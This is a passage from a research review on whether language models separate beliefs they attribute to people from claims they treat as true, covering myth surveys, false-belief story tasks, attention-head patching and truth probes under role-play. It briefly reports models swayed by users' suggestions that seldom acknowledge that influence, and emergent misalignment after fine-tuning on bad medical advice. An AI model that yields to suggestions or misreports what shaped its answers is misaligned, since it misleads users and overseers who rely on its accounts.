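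Nguyen and colleagues also treated a model's probability of saying "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would say yes. They scored each statement by how widely this population agreed on it and how well its members predicted the majority's view. The best model's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.43, compared with 0.60 between two random halves of the human sample. Many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, as if everybody agreed. Asking a model for a percentage is therefore a better way to estimate public belief than using its probability of saying "yes".

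Predicting individuals' beliefs seems harder still. In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) had nine small open models predict which side users of a debating website would take. With no information about the user, the average F1 score was 50.5%, near chance. Adding demographics and the user's earlier opinions raised it to only 57.8%. But the topics were chosen for debate, and where opinion is evenly split, the overall split doesn't help predict any one person's view. These scores are therefore little evidence of whether the models accurately represent how common a belief is.

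### Whether estimates follow the model's own answer

People tend to overestimate how many others share their views, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) describes a study in which students said whether they would walk around campus wearing a "Repent" sign. Students who were willing predicted that 61% of other students would be too, while unwilling students predicted 30%. The paper also repeats psychologist Robyn Dawes's point that this needn't be irrational, because if you know little about other people, your own opinion is a fair sample of one.

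That defence is much weaker for a chat model. Developers train chat models to be more accurate than the public about topics such as the brain, so the fact that a model labels a claim false is poor evidence of public opinion. If the false consensus effect applied to models, they would underestimate how many people believe the myths they label false.

Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 and Mixtral for the effect. They used four everyday dilemmas from a classic study of people, including whether to pay or contest a speeding ticket that contains errors. Each model played a college student. The prompt stated which option the student had chosen and asked what percentage of the public would agree. If the stated choice has no influence, the model should estimate the same support for the first option whichever choice the prompt gives.

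The models' estimates of public support often changed with the position their character held. On a vote about funding space research, GPT-4 estimated 60% support when its character was in favour and 40% when its character was against. Across all models and dilemmas, the difference averaged about 11 points, compared with 19 for the people in the classic study. It varied widely, from zero for two models on the speeding ticket to 40 points for Mixtral on another dilemma.

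This shows a pull towards a choice that the prompt assigned, rather than towards the model's own view. Choi and colleagues assigned the choices because the models nearly always picked the same option when they decided for themselves, which left nothing to compare. When they added an argument for the option that the character hadn't chosen, the effect reversed in all four models on one of the dilemmas. The models may simply have adjusted their estimates towards whichever option the prompt supported. The dilemmas also have no right answer, so the study can't show what happens when a model knows that the majority is wrong.

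Other evidence suggests that the surrounding text can outweigh a model's assigned opinion. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), groups of AI agents discussed a policy that 80% of them privately opposed, though many went along with it in public. Afterwards, the researchers privately asked the dissenting agents how many others opposed it. GPT-4o-mini's average estimate was 66% and GPT-4o's was 49%. An agent that projected its own view onto the group should have guessed high, and these guessed low. (A third model, Kimi-K2.7, supposedly averaged 42%, but the same results have almost none of its agents guessing below 50%, so one of those figures must be wrong.)

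It is therefore still unclear whether a model's estimates of who believes a myth lean towards its own verdict on that myth. The KaBLE errors and the climate study give some reason to expect the estimates to lean towards the truth. The other two experiments mostly show that estimates of opinion change with what the model has just read.

### Myth questionnaires compare endorsement

Two studies gave models the same myth questionnaires that people had answered. The models only had to say whether each statement was true, so the studies did not test whether the models knew what people believe.

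Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked language models about 50 myths from popular psychology, including that we use only 10% of our brains. With a neutral prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model endorsed 8% of them, Llama 3.3 70B endorsed 22% and GPT-4o endorsed 24%. Two groups of psychology students endorsed 51% and 63%. Models generally endorsed more myths when the user began with "I truly believe", and fewer when the user claimed to be very sceptical.

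The scoring is a bit harsh, because some of the 50 myths are arguable. One is that psychiatric labels stigmatize people and cause harm, and answering "true" to that isn't as clearly wrong as endorsing the 10% claim. Still, a few disputed items wouldn't account for the large difference between the models and the students. Models trained on text full of these myths endorse them far less often than people do.

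The second study, *When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026), found the opposite for autism. It tested 178 people in Spain and GPT-4, Claude and Gemini on 18 myths and 10 facts. It reports an error rate of 44.8% for the models and 36.2% for the people. However, the human figure doesn't match the study's results for each statement. On average, about 22% of participants agreed with each myth, and including the facts brings the human error rate to about 24%.

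The paper gives no such breakdown for the models, so nobody can check the 44.8%. The study also scored people and models differently. A person who chose the middle of the five-point scale counted as not believing a myth, but the researchers converted each model's response into a percentage of agreement, so a hedged response could count as partly wrong. These problems make it unwise to conclude from the study that models believe more autism myths than people do.

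Even a perfect questionnaire of this kind would not test whether a model can identify who believes a false claim. A model could reject all 50 psychology myths without being able to identify which ones are popular. The missing experiment would be easy to run because the students' answers are public. Researchers could ask a model what percentage of psychology students believe each of the 50 claims and compare its estimates with the real figures.

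### Wording the questions

The simplest way to improve a question about one person's belief is to add "This is a question about what I said I believe, not about whether it is true." It also helps to ask about a named third person as well as the user, because a large difference between the two suggests that training rewarded correcting the user. An open question such as "What fraction of our brains does Mary think we use?" avoids the bias towards "no" and makes errors easier to identify, since a model that answers "nearly all of it" instead of "ten percent" has given the fact rather than Mary's belief.

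The set should include true beliefs, beliefs that hardly anyone holds, and questions where the right answer is "no". Each question needs a fresh chat, because an earlier question about why people believe a myth could plausibly make the model more likely to endorse it. Koopman and Zuccon saw a similar effect when they had models write a passage in favour of each myth and then gave them that passage to read. Llama 3.3's endorsement rose from 22% to 65% and Gemini's from 8% to 51%.

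Wrong answers are worth reading individually, because similar scores can have very different causes.

| Question | Wrong answer | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|
| "I believe we use only 10% of our brains. Do I believe that?" | "No, that's a myth." | The model answered whether the claim is true |
| The same question | "Undeterminable, since beliefs are personal." | The model doubted that a statement proves a belief |
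| "I believe we use only 10% of our brains. Do I believe we use half?" | "Yes." | The model agrees with whatever the user asks |
| "Do many people believe that we use only 10% of our brains?" | "No, brain scans show that we use nearly all of it." | The model answered whether the claim is true |
| The same question | "No, very few people believe that now." | The model answered the right question and misjudged the public |
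| "What percentage of adults believe that we use only 10% of our brains?" | "10%." | The model may have copied the number from the claim |

The last row is a reason to use myths that don't contain a percentage when asking about populations. The question should also name the population and the date, for example "Out of 100 adults in Spain in 2025, how many would agree that lightning never strikes the same place twice?" Nguyen and colleagues left "most other people" undefined, which is fine for studying common sense but makes an estimate hard to check against a survey. If a model answers 30 and a survey of Spaniards finds 50, the model's estimate might have been for Americans.

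To test whether a model's own answer affects its estimate of how many people believe a myth, a tester can compare several models that disagree about the same myth. Showing that one model gives higher estimates for the myths it endorses isn't enough, because those myths may really be more popular. In an invented example, a survey finds that 60% of adults believe a myth, models that endorse it estimate 70% on average, and models that reject it estimate 45%. The myth's popularity can't explain the 25-point difference, because it is the same for both groups. Weaker models could still produce the difference by both endorsing more myths and estimating less accurately, so the tester should subtract each model's average error across all the myths before comparing.

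## Following a character's mistaken belief in a story

A prompt containing "Mary believes X" states her belief directly. Psychologists have a harder test, the false-belief task, in which the reader has to infer the belief. In the best-known version, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The question is where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back.

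The right answer is the basket, even though the marble is in the box. A reader who tracks only the marble will answer "box". Always naming the first place would give the right answer by luck, so researchers also use a version in which Sally watches Anne move the marble and the right answer is "box". The task also asks where the marble really is, as Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) explain in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. To answer every question correctly, the reader has to remember both places and know where Sally thinks the marble is, which is a simple case of telling apart attributing a claim and endorsing it.

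### Scores on ordinary and altered stories

In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote 12 new stories of this kind, each in 16 versions. Every version mentioned both places twice, and the order varied, so GPT-3 couldn't succeed just by picking the latest or most frequent one. The stories ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Sean thinks the book is in the", and GPT-3 gave the place that matched the character's belief a higher probability than the other place 74.5% of the time. People completed the sentence correctly 82.7% of the time.

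The human score of 82.7% leaves out almost half of the 1,156 participants, mostly because they couldn't say where the object was at the start or the end. If the researchers had dropped only the answers that named neither place, people would have scored 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3. Most of the wrong answers to the checking questions also named neither place, which suggests that those participants weren't really reading. So 82.7% is probably the better estimate for attentive readers, but the gap between people and GPT-3 is less certain than it looks.

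*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models on the same stories. Only 14 responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best models matched GPT-3's 74.5%. Larger models did better, but the largest had about 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

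Small changes to a story can make a model fail. Hu and colleagues give the example of changing what an object is made of, which matters if, say, a character can now see through a bag. The worst failures come from a 2025 study by Sclar and colleagues, who used a program to vary who entered, left, spoke and moved things. On stories chosen to be hard for the models, GPT-4o was right 9% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was never right, according to *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026). Those scores don't measure how well the models do on typical stories, and adults sometimes fail altered versions too.

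Newer models cope better with altered tasks. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new versions of the alterations that GPT-3 had failed on, so that models couldn't have seen them in training. Models trained to reason in writing before answering handled the changes consistently better than other models. The researchers think these models find the right answer more reliably, and see no evidence that they reason about minds in a new way.

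Even a perfect score wouldn't show how a model gets its answers. Hu and colleagues compare this to the mirror test, which an animal passes by touching its own forehead after seeing a red dot there in its reflection. A robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot would pass without recognizing itself. With language models, researchers can at least examine the internal workings.

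### Reading and changing a character's belief

Each layer of a language model computes attention using many small components called heads. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained simple classifiers on the outputs of these heads in Mistral-7B, a small chat model. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, either with Noor watching or without her seeing. A statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" follows the story. The researchers trained some classifiers to detect whether the statement was true in the story, and others to detect whether Noor believed it.

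Many attention heads carried enough information to tell whether the statement was true. Predictions of whether Noor believed it were no better than guessing when made from most heads, but were more than 80% accurate when made from a group in the middle layers.

A classifier can find information that the model never uses, so Zhu and colleagues also steered the model. They took the direction associated with false statements that the character believes and added it to the outputs of the most informative heads. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column counts a story only if the model answered both versions correctly.

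| Model | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 63 | 74 | 38 |

With steering, Mistral got both versions right almost twice as often. DeepSeek improved little, because its accuracy rose when the character had missed the change but fell when the character had seen it. Steering seems to have made it give the outdated answer more often whether or not the character had seen the change. In Mistral, a direction that separated the character's belief from the facts of the story helped, while random directions and the direction for the character's belief alone had almost no effect.

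### Looking up what a character believes

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how Llama-3-70B finds its answer in a simpler kind of story. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The 80-layer model works roughly like this:

1. In layers 20 to 34, it marks the characters and containers by their order in the story. Carla is "second character" and the cup is "second container".
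2. In layers 33 to 38, the token for each drink carries the marks of its character and container. "Coffee" now has the tags "second character" and "second container", as well as its own mark, "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their marks to the final token. Attention matches these against the tags on the drinks and brings back the mark "second drink".
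4. From layer 34 to layer 52, the final token holds this mark, and doesn't yet hold the word "coffee".
5. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses the mark to find the word and fetch it.

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. The best evidence for step 4 comes from copying the final token's hidden state from a second story into the model's run on the original story. In the second story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the right answer is "tea". Copying the hidden state after layer 56 changed the model's answer from "coffee" to "tea", because the hidden state already contained the word. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong in both stories. This makes sense if the copied state contained the mark "first drink", because the first drink in the original story was beer.

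Some stories include a sentence saying that Carla can see what Bob does. The model assigns that sentence its own identifier, which it uses at later tokens to bring information about Bob into its answer about Carla. Because the stories had only two characters, the researchers couldn't determine exactly what that information was.

In these stories, Carla either knows what is in a container or doesn't, in which case the right answer is "unknown". She is never mistaken, so the main experiments show how the model keeps track of who did what, which is only part of following a false belief. But Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also works in the collection that includes Noor's story, where characters can be wrong.

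### A signal that a belief is out of date

To answer the question about Sally, a model also needs something that makes it fetch the old place instead of the new one. Sahin and colleagues looked for this in Qwen2.5-14B, a chat model with 48 layers of 40 heads, or 1,920 heads in all. They used three tasks with the same structure:

- **Belief:** Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice go to find it?
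- **Photograph:** Someone photographs the truck on Elm Avenue before Bob moves it. Where does the photograph show it?
- **Python code:** The program makes a copy of a list with `b = a.copy()` and then changes an item in `a`. What is the same item in `b`?

In all three tasks, the right answer is the old value. Each task also has a version in which nothing is out of date, because Alice watches the move, the photographer arrives after it, or the program uses `b = a`. That line makes both names refer to the same list, so a change made through one name also appears under the other.

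To find the heads responsible, the researchers ran the model on two prompts, the source and the target. They took one head's output at the final token of the source and put it in the same place in the target run. This is called patching. Its effect is

score = (L′(other) − L′(correct)) − (L(other) − L(correct))

Here L is the model's raw score for a possible next token, before it converts the scores to probabilities, and L′ is that score after patching. "Correct" is the right answer to the target prompt, and "other" is the answer that patching should produce if the head does what the researchers suspect.

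The prompts are chosen to distinguish heads that carry a location from heads that signal whether Alice's information is out of date. In one source prompt, the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane while Alice is away, so she would go to Elm Avenue. In the target prompt, the truck moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue while she watches, so she would again go to Elm Avenue. Patching a head that carries the words "Elm Avenue" therefore won't change the answer. Patching a head that signals "her information is out of date" should push the target answer towards Juniper Lane, where the truck started. If patching lowers L for Elm Avenue from 12 to 10 and raises L for Juniper Lane from 9 to 11, the score is (11 − 10) − (9 − 12) = 4.

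The heads with high scores on this comparison were mainly in layers 29 to 35. The researchers then used pairs in which the answers differed but Alice's information was equally up to date in both. On these pairs, the heads with high scores were mainly in layers 36 to 46. The two sets of 1,920 scores were only weakly correlated (*r* = 0.21), so one group of heads seems to detect that a belief no longer matches reality, and a mostly separate group in later layers seems to retrieve the answer.

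If this is right, changing both things at once should involve both groups of heads. Sahin and colleagues added each head's two earlier scores and checked the sum against its score when both things changed. The correlation was 0.98, compared with 0.81 for the first set of scores alone and 0.72 for the second. Most heads score close to zero, so this fit mainly reflects a few dozen active ones. The addition is also approximate, because the best fit gave the answer-fetching scores a weight of 0.79 instead of 1. The correlation was nearly the same in Gemma-2-27B, which is from another model family.

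The early group also responded to photographs and Python variables. Correlations between the heads' scores on the three tasks ranged from 0.76 to 0.87. To check that the signal was similar across tasks, the researchers measured how the outputs of 22 of these heads differed between up-to-date and out-of-date prompts in one task, then used that difference to steer the model in another. The table gives the effect as a percentage of the effect of steering with the second task's own direction.

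| Prompts being steered | Direction from beliefs | Direction from photographs | Direction from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100 | 111 | 75 |
| Photographs | 68 | 100 | 23 |
| Code | 36 | 39 | 100 |

A direction derived from the photograph task changed answers about Alice slightly more effectively than one derived from stories about Alice. This is hard to explain if the model relies on memorized Sally stories or on machinery used only for reasoning about minds. Transfer was much weaker in some other cases, so the tasks share only part of the signal.

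It seems unlikely that the heads are just signalling "use the first place the text mentions". Nobody has ruled this out within the stories, where an outdated belief always points to that place, but the Python programs let the researchers vary position separately. The outputs of the relevant heads depended far more on whether the list was a copy than on where the item appeared, and patching still worked when the answer was in the same position in both programs.

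The last experiment tested whether the signal directs the later heads. Adding it after layer 41 to stories in which Alice had watched the move made the later heads attend more to the old place than to the current one. Removing it from stories in which she hadn't watched the move had the opposite effect. The answers changed less. The model chose the old place 31% of the time when the signal was added, and the current place only 5% of the time when it was removed, so it must have other ways of reaching the answer. Sahin and colleagues haven't tried these experiments on the harder stories that GPT-4o failed on.

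### From Sally's marble to the 10% claim

These experiments are good evidence that a language model can represent two versions of the same situation and answer according to whose view the question asks for. So if one of these models treats the 10% claim as a fact, it is probably not because the model is generally unable to separate beliefs from reality.

Success on these stories doesn't show that models also keep popular myths apart from the truth. A story states where the marble was, who left the room and where the marble went, so the model can look back and retrieve the answer from the text. The question "How much of our brains do most people think we use?" comes with no such text, so the model has to recall from training both that people say 10% and that they are wrong. It could answer every question about Sally correctly without having stored either fact.

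An outdated belief also differs from one that was never true. Sally's belief was true until Anne moved the marble, and the food truck photograph accurately records where the truck used to be. The claim that we use only 10% of our brains was never true, so the model has no earlier value to retrieve. Sahin and colleagues say they haven't shown that their signal is the same as the one that separates true from false statements. Their signal might work better for the claim that the solar system has nine planets, which was the standard answer until 2006, than for the 10% claim.

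The wording of a question about a myth can also reveal the answer. Trott and colleagues (2026) found that models chose the book's old location more often after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". People did the same, to a similar degree. If "thinks" hints at a mistake, then "many people think that we use only 10% of our brains" hints that the claim is false, and a model could call it false without knowing anything about brains. Testers should put some true claims after the same words to measure how much the wording affects the answers.

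Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, come closest to bridging the gap. They built an AI system that plans and runs experiments on other models, and used it to test prompts in which someone holds a false factual belief, such as that hydrogen has atomic number 3. The model then had to complete a sentence about either what is true or what the person thinks. The prompt stated the belief, but the model had to draw on its training for the truth.

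In Pythia-1B, a small base model, turning off one attention head in layer 4 cut accuracy on questions about the person's belief from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on questions about reality stayed at 71%. Turning off three later heads cut accuracy about reality from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy about the belief to 100%. Without those three heads, the model apparently repeated the belief in the prompt whatever the question was. This suggests that the heads normally bring in the stored fact when the question is about reality.

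Much stronger models had the opposite problem. GPT-5.4 was always right about reality but reported the person's belief correctly only 49% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 55% of the time. This is surprising, because the newer models in the KaBLE study were nearly always right about Mary's false beliefs. The multiple-choice format that Wang and colleagues used for these models may be part of the reason. In any case, most of the false beliefs were invented for the test, and the prompt always stated them.

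### An experiment that would bridge the gap

The missing experiment would leave the belief out of the prompt. For each myth, the model would complete two sentences:

- "How much of our brains do we use? The correct answer is"
- "How much of our brains do we use? The answer most people would give is"

The first step is to find an open model that completes both correctly for a good number of myths that surveys confirm are popular. If a model can't do this, there is no separation to look for.

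The next step is to patch a head's output from one topic to another, from the "most people" prompt about whether lightning strikes twice into the "correct answer" prompt about brains. The lightning prompt contains nothing about brains, so the head can't be carrying the figure of 10%. If the answer still moves towards 10%, the head is carrying an instruction to give the popular answer, and the model must have got the figure from its own memory. Researchers could then check whether this head belongs to the group that responds to Alice and the food truck, and whether the direction from the food truck stories has the same effect.

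The experiment needs two kinds of control question. One is about a fact most people know, such as the capital of France, and patching shouldn't change the answer. The other is about a subject with no popular myth, such as how much of our livers we use. If patching produced an answer of 10% there, it would mean that the head merely makes the model say something wrong.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
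|---|---|
| The story heads move answers towards the myth, and the controls don't change | The model handles public opinion partly as it handles a character's belief |
| Only other heads do this | The model separates the myth from the fact, but by a different route |
| The story heads also spoil the control answers | The heads disrupt factual recall in general |
| No single head has an effect | The work may be spread over many heads, or the model may not separate the two in this way |

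The last result would be the hardest to interpret. Wang and colleagues needed 25 heads to account for answers about reality in Pythia-2.8B, but only three in the smaller model. Researchers should therefore patch groups of heads as well as single ones before concluding that a model has no such mechanism.

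## Changing who is said to be speaking

A tester can also check for attribution by keeping a claim fixed and changing its source. The tester could put "Libras have friendly personalities" after "according to astrologers" or "according to doctors", or tell the model to answer as a particular historical figure. If the model attributes the claim, its answer should change with the source while the probe's truth score for the claim stays the same. If the truth score changes too, either the source has changed how the model represents the claim, or the probe was tracking what the speaker would say.

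Because "According to astrologers, Libras have friendly personalities" is true, it is cleaner to name the source first and then score the bare claim. Naming a source may also raise or lower the scores of all statements, so the tester should subtract the change in a similar false claim that the source would reject:

gap = (change in the believed claim's score) − (change in the rejected claim's score)

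Suppose the role of an astrologer raises the Libra claim from 0.20 to 0.25 and lowers "Mars is a moon of Jupiter" from 0.20 to 0.10. The gap is 0.05 − (−0.10) = 0.15, although the Libra claim rose by only 0.05. The gap can therefore be large even if the role barely moves the astrological claim towards true.

### Answers that follow the stated source

"According to" prompting dates from 2023, when Orion Weller and colleagues added phrases such as "according to Wikipedia" to prompts. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution*, describe the aim as grounding a model's answers in its training data, and report that the prompts did affect how well grounded the answers were. (The survey uses "attribution" to mean citing evidence for an answer, which is a different thing from attributing a belief to someone.)

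The training data contains the myths too, so a model might repeat a myth after "according to my horoscope" and correct it after "according to Wikipedia". This would show that the model has learned what each source tends to say, without showing which version it treats as true.

The source can also be the user. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, asked eleven frontier models 1,708 questions and added suggestions of the form "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." They counted a model as swayed if it gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present but gave that answer at most once in four tries without it. Depending on the model, wrong suggestions swayed it on 0.6% to 5.9% of ordinary trivia questions and 3.1% to 11.8% of TruthfulQA questions.

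Models seem easier to push towards a popular misconception than towards a wrong trivia answer. That would make sense if the misconception is already a fairly likely answer, so that a hesitant suggestion from the user is enough to make the model give it. But the misconception questions, which come from TruthfulQA, are also often vaguer and leave more room for a suggestion, while trivia questions have one short right answer. The count also leaves out any myth that a model repeats without the user suggesting it, since that answer doesn't depend on the user.

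The way a prompt labels information also affects the model's response. Zhou and colleagues put an answer in the system prompt (the developer's instructions, which come before the conversation) and presented it either as an answer key "for grading only" or as a neutral note. They tested both versions on the same 105 trivia questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer. GPT-5's response depended on the supplied answer in 8 cases when it was presented as an answer key and in 86 when it was presented as a neutral note.

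Running the question with and without the source is a much more reliable test of the source's influence than asking the model about it. When a user's suggestion had determined the answer, nine of the eleven models attributed the answer to it only 1% to 31% of the time.

### Fifteen historical roles

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, measured the truth score as well as the answer. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, a large chat model, 15 roles: ten historical people, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five generic characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each role, another model wrote 120 false claims the person would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 false claims on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Because both sets are false, the truth of the claims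 can't explain a difference between them.

They created the roles in four ways:

- **System prompt:** a description of the person, their era and the limits of their knowledge.
- **Examples:** up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life, without the person's name.
- **Fine-tuning:** further training on 300 answers written in character.
- **Character training:** a longer process in which the model learns from a written account of the person's outlook, then from descriptions of itself in character.

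For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on bad medical advice. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated areas. After the training, 6% of the model's answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, up from none.

Sturgeon and colleagues trained the truth probe, a logistic regression, on 800 true and 800 false statements. They rescaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1, and trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. They also tested the models' answers by making the model assert a false claim, then either asking "Are you sure? Many experts disagree" or asking a further question whose answer depended on the claim.

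| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Movement of truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a role | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

When asked who they were, the fine-tuned models answered as the character 98% of the time. Yet the false claims that people of the era believed moved only a twentieth of the way from false to true. The models also abandoned most of these claims when challenged, often while staying in character. They weren't giving in to every challenge, because they defended 65% of the true claims that people of the era accepted. The models seem to have been attributing the false claims to the character much more than endorsing them.

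The rows of the table aren't strictly comparable. The +0.28 is for claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, while the 56% and 82% cover 13 kinds of falsehood. The +0.12 also seems to measure something different from the other two. Sturgeon and colleagues present it as a rise, but elsewhere they give the same figure, +0.124, as the gap between believed and rejected claims.

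To check that the misaligned model hadn't just received more training, they trained an Ada Lovelace role on the same number of examples. With about 7,000 examples each, the role's claims moved by +0.17 and the misaligned model's by +0.44. Because +0.44 is well above the +0.28 in the main result, it is more certain which kind of training has the larger effect than how large the effects are.

The closest things to popular myths in the misaligned model's test set were conspiracy theories, such as the claim that a Hollywood studio staged the moon landing. These moved by +0.16 in Llama but only +0.02 in Qwen 3 8B, a smaller model. Ordinary factual falsehoods hardly moved in either. Training that changes a model's attitude to atrocities can apparently also change how it represents some popular falsehoods, though the effect varies a lot between models.

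### A possible signal for "believed by them"

In an appendix, Sturgeon and colleagues ask whether "this person would believe it" and "it is true" are the same thing inside the model. They trained a second classifier to separate the false claims that the era believed from those it rejected, and it was right 95.2% of the time. They then compared its direction, *u*, with the truth direction, *w*:

cosine = (*u* · *w*) / (|*u*| |*w*|)

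The cosine between the two directions was −0.003, where 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. Moving a hidden state along one direction would therefore leave its score on the other almost unchanged.

The truth probe's scores before rescaling are consistent with this. They averaged +0.41 for true claims that people of the era accepted, −1.10 for false claims they believed, and −0.97 for false claims they rejected. If the probe tracked what people used to believe, it should have scored the believed false claims above the rejected ones, but it scored them slightly lower. This is the most direct evidence so far that a model can have one signal for truth and a separate one for what a group of people believed.

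The evidence that the second signal is about belief is weaker. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most unrelated directions are nearly at right angles to each other, so a direction for sentence length could easily have passed the same test. The cosine is good evidence that the second direction isn't the truth direction, but it can't show what the second direction represents.

The way the claims were written suggests another explanation. The prompt for believed claims specified superseded theories and mainstream misconceptions, while the prompt for rejected claims specified a mixture that included "Fabricated historical claims about events before 1882". A classifier could get many of these right by separating theories from invented events, without representing anyone's beliefs. Training a simple classifier on the words alone would show how much of the 95.2% this explains.

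A better test would keep the claim fixed and change the role. Darwin would accept the claim about the aether, and Alan Turing, who is also among the 15, presumably wouldn't. If the signal rises for Darwin and not for Turing, differences in wording can't explain it. Sturgeon and colleagues may already have the data for this, because they scored 14,400 statements with 30 role-trained models (these 15 roles and 15 others, mostly fictional).

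Discarded theories also differ from myths that people still believe. Most modern text that mentions the aether says it doesn't exist, so a probe that tracked present-day opinion would also score the claim that it exists as false. It might not give that score to the claim that we use only 10% of our brains.

### Whether a role moves the truth score too

Roles affected believed and rejected claims differently, which would not be expected if truth and belief were completely separate in the model. With the original probe, before rescaling, the gap in favour of believed claims was +0.86 for the system prompt, +0.46 for 32 examples, +0.93 for fine-tuning and +0.56 for character training. The gap was positive for all 15 roles with the system prompt and with fine-tuning.

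These gaps look large next to the +0.05 partly because they are in different units and measure something else. At the layer for which the paper gives a breakdown, the system prompt lowered the scores of all kinds of statement, including true ones, but lowered those of believed claims least. The fine-tuned models also had the system prompt during the test, and the prompt alone produced a gap of +0.86, so fine-tuning seems to have added very little. When Sturgeon and colleagues retrained the probe for each model and used the 0-to-1 scale, the gap at layer 56 was almost zero after fine-tuning and +0.20 after character training.

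Two controls tested whether the gap came from the role. One replaced the 32 facts about the person with facts about other people in the study. The other used encyclopedia facts about unrelated subjects, such as Antarctica.

| Text before the claim | Gap in Llama 3.3 70B | Gap in Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the person | +0.88 | +1.18 |
| Facts about other people in the study | +0.67 | −0.27 |
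| Encyclopedia passages | +0.36 | −0.16 |
| Encyclopedia-style facts written by a model | +0.33 | −2.24 |

The claim in Sturgeon and colleagues' discussion that control facts fail to reproduce the gap holds for Qwen, but in Llama the facts about other people reproduced three quarters of it. This may be because most of those people also lived in the past, so their biographies suggest a historical speaker too. It is harder to explain why facts about Antarctica shifted Llama toward Victorian science.

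The Llama controls have a more basic problem, because they come from layer 30. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe on plain statements and tested it on statements in a chat. At layers 24 to 30, it separated true from false no better than chance, while at layer 56 it reached an AUROC of 0.92. The Llama controls therefore give little evidence about truth in either direction, and somebody should repeat them at layer 56.

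The evidence of a real shift is better for character training. To check that the retrained probe wasn't just detecting the topics that the era cared about, the researchers removed the believed-versus-rejected direction from each hidden state:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*

Here *u* has length 1, so *h*′ has no component along *u*. With that component removed, the gap was still 61% of its original size in Llama and 78% in Qwen. The character-trained Llama models also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. Removing one direction may leave other traces of the topic, but the two results together make it likely that character training changed more than how the model speaks.

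The simplest reading of ordinary role-play is that the role changes the model's answer but mostly not the truth score. This fits the theory that models learn different kinds of speaker and can answer as each one would. The score isn't completely independent of the role, so a small rise under a role doesn't show that the model now represents the claim as true.

### Text that shouldn't affect the score

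In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested how the text before a claim affects truth probes. One question was when the shortest period of daylight occurs in New York. The statement that New York is in the northern hemisphere should make "December" more likely and "June" less likely, while a string of random characters should not affect either.

They measured the effect of irrelevant text relative to that of relevant text:

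error = |*p*(claim after irrelevant text) − *p*(claim alone)| / |*p*(claim after relevant text) − *p*(claim alone)|

An error of 0 is ideal, and an error of 1 means that irrelevant text moved the score as far as relevant text did. For Llama 2 7B, a logistic regression probe trained on claims without any preceding text was 93% accurate on claims with supporting text. Its average score was 0.50 for a claim alone, 0.78 when the text supported the claim and 0.24 when the text contradicted it. But its error was 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated sentences. Training on claims that came with relevant text lowered these errors to 0.52 and 0.58 for the most accurate probe.

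The measure is a bit harsh because it counts movements in both directions, which can cancel out over many claims, and becomes very large whenever the relevant text has little effect. Still, it means a score can move after "according to doctors" simply because there are more words in front of the claim. A useful control is a source of about the same length whose opinion carries no weight, such as "according to plumbers".

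Schouten and colleagues also compared OLMo 7B with a version trained to follow instructions. The later layers of the instruction-trained version responded more strongly to whether the text called an earlier statement correct or incorrect. They suggest this training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when the model would otherwise represent them as false. If so, an article that asserts the 10% claim could affect a chat model's truth score more than a base model's.

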